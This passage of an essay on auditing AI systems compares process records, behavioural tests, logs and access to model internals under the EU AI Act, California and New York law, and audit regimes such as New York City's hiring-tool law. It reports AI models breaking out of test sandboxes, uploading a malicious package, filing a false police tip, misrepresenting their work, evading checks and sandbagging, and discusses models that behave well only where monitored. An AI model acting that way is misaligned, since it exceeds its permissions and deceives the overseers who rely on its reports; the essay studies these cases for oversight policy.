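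Anthropic found these actions in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents* (2026). It had already started searching its records because of more serious incidents. Earlier that summer, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations to find out what had happened. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

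Anthropic used the logs to identify both the damage and its cause. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library used by programmers around the world. The case strongly supports Bryson's view that an investigator should start with what people did, because examining the weights would not have revealed the open connection.

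The same case shows the limits of reading documents without logs. The file for those tests would have listed isolation from the internet as a precaution, because everyone involved thought it was in place. An auditor who read the file would have accepted this honest mistake. The limit on the fetching tool did exist, but Claude got around it. As for the murder tip, Claude's job was to look things up online, and probably nobody would have listed false police reports as a risk of that job.

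### Adding tests and monitoring

Defenders of process auditing can accept all of this. They might say they never promised that an official could predict a model's behaviour from a list of what went into it. A proper record includes behavioural tests before release and continuous monitoring afterwards, and if the model still does something unexpected, whoever took too few precautions is held responsible. An auditor has to ask why a model under test could submit forms on real websites and why the company took two months to notice, and she can ask both without having foreseen the false tip.

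This is a strong reply, partly because it gives companies a reason to look for surprises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that since the summer the company has added a monitor that blocks attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also ran automated checks on recent tests of unreleased models and found several faulty settings that the models had used, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. Auditors now have something specific to check at other laboratories too. They should also expect monitoring to start during testing, since the trouble in these cases came before release or inside the company.

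Outsiders who have the logs can do some of the monitoring without a theory of training or seeing the model's weights. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI to write software. In about 2 percent, the AI seriously misrepresented what it had achieved, and in about 2 percent it evaded checks on its work, for instance by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved it.

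Tests before release are less able to catch rare behaviour. Anthropic publishes results from about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which another model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. That is a respectable test. But if a model did something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions, the chance that 4,100 sessions would include no example is

(1 − 1/10,000)^4,100 ≈ 0.66

or about two in three. A service with 50 million sessions a day would then produce 5,000 examples a day.

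The sessions also have to resemble real use. Anthropic concedes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a claim about safety is only as sound as the test behind it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results when the information was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so the models may have failed partly because they misunderstood the test's purpose. An auditor with only these results would have judged the models too harshly, and a different set of tests might have made her too lenient. Auditors can find out which by comparing the tests with logs of real use, which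 is another reason to keep the logs.

Monitoring also has limits, Shen and colleagues note, because every method for detecting anomalies needs someone to specify what counts as one, and developers or others can game a fixed set of measures. They also ask what a company should log now so that an auditor can later check whether it treated a group unfairly, even if nobody had thought of that group at the time. Keeping everything would solve that problem, but logged conversations contain many personal details, which is why Bryson would have some systems delete their logs.

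The reply therefore defends Bryson's recommendation better than her premise. Records still belong near the top of regulators' lists, because without them regulators can't find out who did what or whether anyone was watching. But tests and logs, which are evidence of how the model behaves, do the most to reveal surprises. The objective and the data mainly help regulators decide what to test and, afterwards, explain what they found.

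The reply also holds only if the first surprise is survivable and someone can see it. The false murder tip met both conditions. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon might meet neither, and a laboratory that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ability to monitor the model's use. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of the situation in which Mythos 5 had done damage. They took harmful actions much less often, though still at rates the company found concerning, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right about that, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

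A reward-seeking model would be particularly hard to catch by monitoring. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as a kind of grader, so such a model might behave well wherever it expected a monitor. The company would then collect months of logs showing no misbehavior, which would be good evidence about the places it had monitored but very little evidence about anywhere else.

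## What AI laws now require: documents, tests or explanations

As of December 2026, the main AI laws in Europe and the United States require companies to keep records. The European law also requires developers of the most capable language models to test them. None of these laws requires anyone to explain how a neural network works inside. People who want reasons for a decision about themselves mostly rely on older privacy and credit laws.

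### The bank's file

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider of such a system (the company that develops it or puts its name on it) must write technical documentation before selling or using the system and keep the documentation up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the file's minimum contents, which resemble the human decisions that Bryson wants on record. A bank that builds its own model will have to write down its main design choices and the reasons for them, its assumptions about the people it scores, what the model is "designed to optimise for", where the training data came from, and how staff selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. If the bank trained its model to predict late payments but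 used the score as if it measured the risk of default, an auditor could spot that from the file, just as she could have spotted the health-care algorithms that used cost as a measure of illness.

The Act contains less about explanation. Annex IV covers the system's "general logic" and the technical measures that help its users interpret the results. *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The deployer here is the bank, so Article 13 gives the refused applicant no explanation. If the bank built the model itself, it would be both the writer and the reader of the instructions. The article doesn't require an interpretable model either, and the provider has to supply information for explaining and interpreting outputs only "where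 applicable". A bank might argue that a chart of SHAP shares is enough, although the comparison group it chooses can change which input looks like the main reason.

The duty to keep logs is firmer. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An applicant who complains promptly about a mistyped income should therefore find the evidence preserved, but if the applicant takes a year to discover the error, the logs may have been deleted.

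The Act also ranks the evidence that officials may demand. Under Article 74, they get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data where they need it. They may see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only if tests and checks based on the documents and data have failed to establish this. Annex VII sets a similar condition for the independent bodies that certify some systems, which may examine the trained model and its parameters, including the weights, only after exhausting all other reasonable means. European law therefore treats white-box access as a last resort, much as Bryson's ranking does.

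For credit and most other listed uses, though, no independent body certifies the system. The provider checks its own system against the requirements, and the first outsider to read the bank's file may be a financial supervisor, after the bank has begun using the system to refuse people credit.

### When the duties apply

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The dates below are from the original Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council in July 2026.

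| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models; tests of the most capable ones | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as credit and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in products that EU safety law covers | 2 August 2028 |
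| High-risk rules for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030 |

According to the July regulation, the delay is due to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. The standards matter for explanation because Article 13 leaves open what counts as "sufficiently transparent", and engineers on standards committees will probably do much to decide it.

The new dates also give banks a reason to launch models sooner. A private company that puts a high-risk system into use before December 2027 has to follow the rules only if it later significantly changes the system's design. A bank that launches its model in November 2027 could therefore avoid writing the file, and could argue that retraining the model every year on newer loans doesn't change its design.

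### The laboratory's file

The laboratory's language model falls under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. *Article 53* requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model, give this documentation to officials on request, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model's weights under an open-source licence are exempt from all of these duties except publishing the summary, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

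The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that figure is

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text in the training data

where the parameters are mostly the weights. A model with 100 billion parameters that trained on 10 trillion pieces of text would have needed about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the line. One with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ and is well above it. Developers above the line have further duties under *Article 55*, which include evaluating the model with state-of-the-art methods, attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses, reducing the risks they find, and reporting serious incidents.

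The file that *Annex XI* describes is similar to the one for the bank. It covers the main design choices, the training methods, what the model "is designed to optimise for", and the type and origin of the data. Developers of the most capable models must also describe their tests in detail. An auditor could use the entry on the data's origin to find out whether another model wrote some of the training text, which matters for subliminal learning. But a developer could complete the file without keeping copies of the model from different stages of training. Researchers needed such copies to see that o3 was increasingly trying to please its grader. The Commission can amend Annex XI as technology develops, so it could add saved copies to it without a new law.

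Since August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has also been responsible for most systems that developers build on their own models, such as chatbots. The July regulation lets its officials enter a company's premises, question staff, and order the company to keep data, give access to a system and provide "explanations relating to" it. The regulation doesn't specify whether that means an account of the model's internals or of what people did, so an official could try to get both. If a company refuses an inspection, the AI Office can charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses, or up to €5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion.

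### A model report and five samples

Article 55 doesn't define a good test. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which according to the European Commission concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. Developers that don't sign have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

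A signatory has to send the AI Office a report on a model before releasing it. This report is the fullest process record in any of the texts discussed here. It covers how the company trained the model and on what data, the instructions it puts before each conversation, why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what would make that judgement wrong, and how it decided to release the model. An official investigating a disaster could use the account of that decision to find out whether managers had overruled a warning.

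The report must also contain all the test results that bear on the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test. This lets officials check that a test measured what the company claims. It isn't enough to find rare faults. If a model misbehaves in 2 percent of conversations, the chance that five random ones include no example is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

and an official would need about 150 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The AI Office can request more samples, and it should do so routinely.

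Samwald and colleagues list a model's ability to recognise a test (evaluation awareness) as a possible source of risk, and they require developers to use methods that reduce the chance of a model hiding what it can do (sandbagging). One method they suggest, further training, was also the most useful precaution in the British sandbagging game. After release, developers must give a number of outside researchers free access to the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules and publish what they find.

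The code is vaguer about model internals. It treats a lack of "appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of risk, but its examples of test methods don't include examining activations. Under the code, testers should have access to activations and gradients "as appropriate". The developer initially decides what is appropriate, partly by weighing the risk of the weights being stolen. The model report must describe the access testers had, so an official can at least see if a company let outside testers only send queries, and ask why.

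Developers must normally bring in outside testers before release. They may skip this if they look early and can't find anyone qualified, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The second exception applies only if the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks and the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no differences that would materially increase the risk. This saves work on small updates. But a developer can truthfully report that it knows of no difference if it hasn't looked for one, and the early and late versions of o3 differed in a way that only a special test revealed.

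The code also suggests giving testers at least 20 working days for most risks. One person working full-time for 20 days puts in 160 hours, which is how long the British auditors had spent when they misjudged four of five models. A team would get more done in 20 days, but that is still a low minimum for deciding whether a model is hiding something.

### California, New York and Washington

The United States has no general AI law, so the firmest duties come from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they test for and address catastrophic risks, how they protect unreleased weights, and who inside the company makes sure staff follow the rules. When they release a model,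 they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and any outside involvement in them. They have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger.

Under California's SB 53, each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine companies up to $1 million for breaking theirs. The law doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

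The incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report include a model deceiving them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law doesn't specify how developers should detect this, so they could use logs, written reasoning or activations. This seems sensible while the tools are changing, because a company that finds probes useful will use them and officials don't have to choose a technique. But a company can't report deception it hasn't detected, so one that searches less thoroughly will have fewer incidents to report.

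New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial services department will oversee them.

At the federal level, companies' commitments are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set out a voluntary framework for testing models. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's now-preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the controls work,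 and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

The accord is almost purely a process audit, and doesn't mention explanations or access to internals. It goes further than SB 53 by including an outside auditor, but no official can fine a company that doesn't hire one. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising self-regulation and reports that Amodei called it only "a start". It may carry more legal weight than these descriptions suggest. If a signatory's model harms someone, the victim's lawyer could cite the accord as evidence of what the leading companies themselves considered reasonable care. Bryson expects industry practice to become law in this way.

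*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on an October proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Most record-keeping rules overlook this. Bryson's case for records depends on people making the decisions. If one model selects the training data for the next, or writes the programs that grade it, an entry such as "we filtered the data" no longer shows what anyone decided. The European code already covers part of this. A model report must describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or test other models, and how the company plans to use AI in further development over the next six months.

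### What bank supervisors accept

Banks had to justify their models to supervisors long before there were AI laws. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another American banking regulator issued guidance that treated models as a source of risk. They expected someone with no stake in a model to check that its design was sound, monitor its performance, and compare its predictions with what happened. They also expected documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked and where it might fail. If a supplier wouldn't reveal how a model worked, the bank was expected to rely more on testing, such as changing the inputs or comparing the model with others.

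The guidance required three of the four kinds of evidence that a regulator can demand: records, tests, and the bank reviewers' understanding of the design. Reviewers could understand a weighted sum of a few dozen inputs, but a neural network is much harder to understand.

Canada's Guideline E-23 extends this approach to AI. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers a model's whole life, from the reasons for building it to its retirement. It sets stricter expectations for riskier models. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) wrote in July that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

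In 2025 the Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors around the world, published a paper on what supervisors should do when a bank can't explain its model. *Managing explanations* notes that rules on model risk often rest on the unstated assumption that a bank can explain its models, and that explanation methods such as SHAP have serious limitations. It suggests that supervisors might accept a complex model that performs better than an explainable one, provided the bank understands and manages the risks. If the bank uses the model to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses, supervisors could restrict the model to certain kinds of loan or set a minimum for the result.

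Suppose a standard formula would require €100 million of capital for a group of loans, but a bank's unexplained model produces a figure of €50 million. If the floor is 70 percent of the standard figure, the bank must hold at least €70 million. The supervisor doesn't need to know why the model's figure is so low, because the floor limits the damage if it is wrong. The idea is persuasive where the harm is a sum of money and a cautious alternative exists for comparison. It works less well for the woman whose application the bank refused, because a floor under the bank's capital doesn't help her. There is also no obvious floor for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

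### Harm that is hard to prove

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes that harm is more likely because AI systems are opaque and people often don't know that one is affecting them. The committee lists a lack of transparency and the difficulty of finding out what caused a harm as separate problems with existing protections.

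A rejected job applicant may learn that an employer used a model and what information went into it. To prove discrimination, though, she would also need other applicants' results, which the employer has. Records and tests could help her, but only if the law gives someone on her side the right to see them.

The committee also criticises the law for letting large developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though these organisations often have less money and are less able to find the fault. A hospital or a small employer has little power to insist on the kind of contract Bryson recommends, which would pass damages back to the supplier. The committee calls for an AI Bill, a dedicated regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses, but Britain has no general AI law yet.

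Another approach is to make the defendant bear the consequences of opacity. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. This gives a developer that can explain its model a reason to do so, as Lambin and Raizonville expect of firms that have to prove their innocence. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it does not compensate someone who was denied a loan or a job interview.

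### Public money for looking inside

Governments have been more willing to fund research on the internals of AI models than to require companies to examine them. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a project at Northeastern University that lets outside researchers study the internals of large open-weight models. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan recommended a research programme on interpretability. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund, with Canadian and industry partners, for alignment research, including interpretability.

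These are small sums. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, according to Basu, which is roughly 1,500 times the British fund when it began. Public funds this small can pay for tools and auditing games on open-weight models, but they can't give outsiders a close look at the leading closed models. That requires the developers' agreement or a law that compels them to give access.

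### The pattern

The table compares the main texts as they stand in December 2026, including some that don't apply yet.

| Law or agreement | Process record | Behavioural tests | Explanation to individuals | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (listed uses from December 2027) | Required | Required | For some decisions, under Article 86 | Last resort |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Required | Required | None | Commission can demand technical access |
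| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Detailed report before release | Required of signatories, usually with outsiders | None | "As appropriate" |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports | Summary of the developer's own assessments | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | None | None |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Controls, outside audit, board oversight | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment | None | None |
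| Canada's E-23 (from May 2027) | Required | Review and monitoring | None | Lender accounts for the model to its supervisor |
| GDPR and US credit law | Some | None specific to AI | Required | None |

Lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic have put records first and tests second. Individuals get explanations almost entirely under laws that predate the current AI boom. Nobody is routinely required to examine a model's internals. Apart from the credit and privacy laws, these requirements are close to Bryson's order of priorities.

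This agreement should not count as evidence that she is right, because the texts are not independent of one another. The EU adapted its high-risk rules from the law on the safety of products such as machines and toys, which already relied on technical files and declarations. California's law requires a kind of framework that several leading developers were already publishing. Lawmakers also tend to require what officials can check. An inspector can tell in an afternoon whether someone signed a test report, whereas specialists might study a model's activations for a month and still misinterpret them.

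Companies influence the choice too, as Google did when it lobbied against access to source code. Most of these duties are too new to have a record of success or failure. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and no bank will have to produce an Annex IV file until the end of 2027.

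## How well audits of AI developers and users have worked

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must hire an auditor every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. Few employers have posted anything, and the city department in charge missed most of the faults in the audits they posted. This weakens Bryson's argument, which depends on someone competently checking what companies did.

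### A law that employers can leave

The audit is simple arithmetic. For each sex and racial group, the auditor works out the share of applicants whom the tool selected, or who scored above the median, and compares it with the share for the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.7. American officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, Local Law 144 does not require employers to do anything about a disparity that an audit finds, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies if it posts the figure.

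For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these audits in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The rest may have broken the law, or the law may not have applied to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 45 percent of the weight, and nothing else as much, is covered, but one that gives the same tool's score and an interview 40 percent each is not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see the weights. A missing audit therefore can't show that an employer broke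 the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Even an employer that knows it is covered has a reason not to post its audit. The fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, while a posted ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a far more expensive discrimination case. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8. This would be expected if employers mostly post good results, though the study couldn't prove that they do.

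*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits from the law's first 16 months, with less favorable results. It found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them, which is compatible with the earlier figure because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. In 83 percent, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the rest.

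Missing data can change the result completely. Suppose a tool selects half of the most successful group and 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to another group, whose ratio is therefore 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all of them belong to the second group, its selection rate lies between

45 / 150 = 0.30 and (45 + 50) / 150 = 0.63

and its ratio could be anything from 0.6 to about 1.27. On this assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70 percent of the ratios could really be below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

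Some audits barely tested the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little real data, and 16 percent of the reports used it. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so such an audit would make almost any tool look fair.

Access to the models' internals would have fixed very little of this. A tool's weights don't reveal how heavily an employer relies on its score, or the race of an applicant who left the question blank. The vendor's cooperation would have helped more. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's systems and training data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm or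 what evidence she collects. If she could query the tool, she could submit paired applications, as the inspector did at the bank.

### Thirty-two companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. It had received none by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Few applicants know when a tool has scored them, and those who did know would have had trouble reaching the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the New York State Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent were misrouted. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that an operator told one caller to take the complaint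 to the employer.

The Comptroller's review, published in December 2025, found that the department had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the posting of results. The department hadn't used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 employers had published something, so they had at least tried to comply.

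The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full, and will ask companies to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. But it refused to set up a way of finding violations that nobody had complained about. It pleaded limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Under null compliance, it could hardly have had any. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.)

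Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. But the city is slow to check its own use of AI. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use.

The department's failure has less to do with opaque models than any other in this record. The Comptroller's staff found 17 problems where the department had found one, without examining the inner workings of any hiring tool.

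### Platforms and their accountants

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the worst mistake in New York's law, which lets employers decide whether it applies to them. The EU law requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission decides which services those are, and a platform that disagrees has to challenge the decision in court.

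Large accounting firms did much of the first round of audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's owner hired Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors of hiring tools in New York. The auditor gives a conclusion for each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so several platforms received negative opinions although they had met most of their duties. A platform whose opinion isn't fully positive has a month to set out what it will change, or why it won't follow a recommendation.

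So these auditors were willing to fail their clients, which is surprising given the record in New York. Researchers have worried mostly about platforms choosing and paying their own auditors. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, while the law was still a draft, that this could make auditors captive to the platforms. The final Act forbids fees that depend on the result, bars an auditor that has recently sold the platform related services, and makes platforms change auditors after ten years. But after its first audit, an auditor can still hope to be rehired for nine more years. Some of the duties are also vague. A platform must assess the risks it poses to civic discourse and to people's mental health, but there is no agreed way to measure these, so an auditor may end up checking whether the platform followed a method it chose itself.

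The first fine under the Act did not result from the audits. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million because its verification badges misled users, its advertising archive was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit. Officials could establish all three faults without seeing X's ranking model, but they might need to experiment on the model to learn whether it recommends harmful videos to teenagers. An accountant's positive opinion is least convincing on duties like protecting teenagers from such videos.

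### What model developers disclose

Developers of large language models have had few outside audits of this kind, so the longest record covers what they choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives each developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. The average score was 37 in October 2023, rose to 58 in May 2024 after the researchers invited companies to submit information, and fell to about 40 in December 2025. That year IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

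The researchers had revised the criteria by then, so the fall isn't all due to growing secrecy. But the gap between IBM and the lowest scorers shows that companies could disclose much more if they wanted to. They revealed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Someone with a model's weights could count its parameters, but couldn't learn from them how much text the developer had used, where it had come from, or how many people ask the model for medical advice.

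The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true or whether the company keeps its promises. Companies have sometimes reported their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed some tests three days later than its safety policy required, and that it had run some without basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The second lapse is more worrying, because a model that should fail can pass a test that doesn't bring out its abilities.

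In February 2026 the Midas Project, an outside watchdog group, made a more serious accusation that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore California's new law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for such a model in case it acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the requirement only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it believed this one could not.

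OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided that its own product fell outside it, which is close to what happened in New York. Examining the model's activations wouldn't have settled what the rule meant. Outside testers could have checked how long the model could work alone, and an independent reader could have asked OpenAI to clarify the rule before the release.

### Letting firms write the plan

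Most of the new AI laws rely on what scholars call management-based regulation. A firm identifies the risks of its own operations, writes a plan to control them, follows the plan, and revises it when something goes wrong. Officials check the plan and whether the firm followed it. *Leashes, not guardrails*, by Coglianese and Crum, argues for using this method on AI because AI systems are too varied, and change too fast, for regulators to write fixed rules in advance. A ban on using race as an input, for instance, doesn't stop a model from learning to discriminate by postcode. A firm that must look for such problems itself has a better chance of finding them.

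They give the example of the Uber test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. This seems plausible, though the need for such testing is easier to see in hindsight.

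The method has worked in older industries. Several American states required factories to write plans for reducing toxic pollution. In 2007, Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws and reported that plants that had to write plans had cut their releases by roughly 30 percent more. The effect faded after about six years. Her figures came from the plants' own reports, so some of the improvement may not have been real. Coglianese and Crum also cite a fall in foodborne illness after the US government required juice makers to adopt safety plans.

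Juice is a more favourable case than it looks because, whatever else is in its plan, a juice maker must treat the juice so as to cut the most important germ at least 100,000-fold, and microbiologists know how to measure that. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) thinks it is reasonable to let firms decide how to manage risks in a field such as food safety, where people understand the risks well. With AI, neither firms nor regulators have an established science for measuring the danger or removing it, so firms that write their own plans also end up deciding how much danger the public should accept.

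The bank's loan model is closer to juice because its supervisor can set a limit on errors or on the gap between groups, and the bank can measure both. Nobody has a similar measure of how likely a chatbot is to deceive its users. Researchers could provide one if they could reliably detect deception from a model's activations, and that possibility is the strongest reason in this record for funding research on model internals.

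Coglianese and Crum themselves warn that firms may "go through the motions" and produce plans only for show. They conclude that regulators or third parties must audit the plans, so whether this approach works depends on how good the auditors are.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, the state regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. It assigned auditors to those plants by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

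Under the old rules, auditors kept reporting pollution just below the legal limit at plants that exceeded it. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then polluted less, presumably because they could no longer buy a good report.

The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. It also concerned a quantity that a second engineer could remeasure. But it was a randomised trial, and no method of auditing AI has been tested in one. The reforms didn't require anyone to understand how the factories worked, and they are cheap to copy. A city could assign auditors to employers by lottery, collect the fees itself, and rerun one audit in ten. A rerun would have caught the random numbers in New York.

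### Five proposals for better auditors

Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want the law to require audits by a profession with common standards, under government oversight. Auditors would examine the data, the model and how a company uses it. In their main example, customers complain that an insurer charges too much in some parts of town. The auditor submits test applications and confirms the pattern. She then searches the company's systems and finds old data from a time when many young drivers lived in those areas. She finds the cause using tests and records, but she needs more access than a customer would have.

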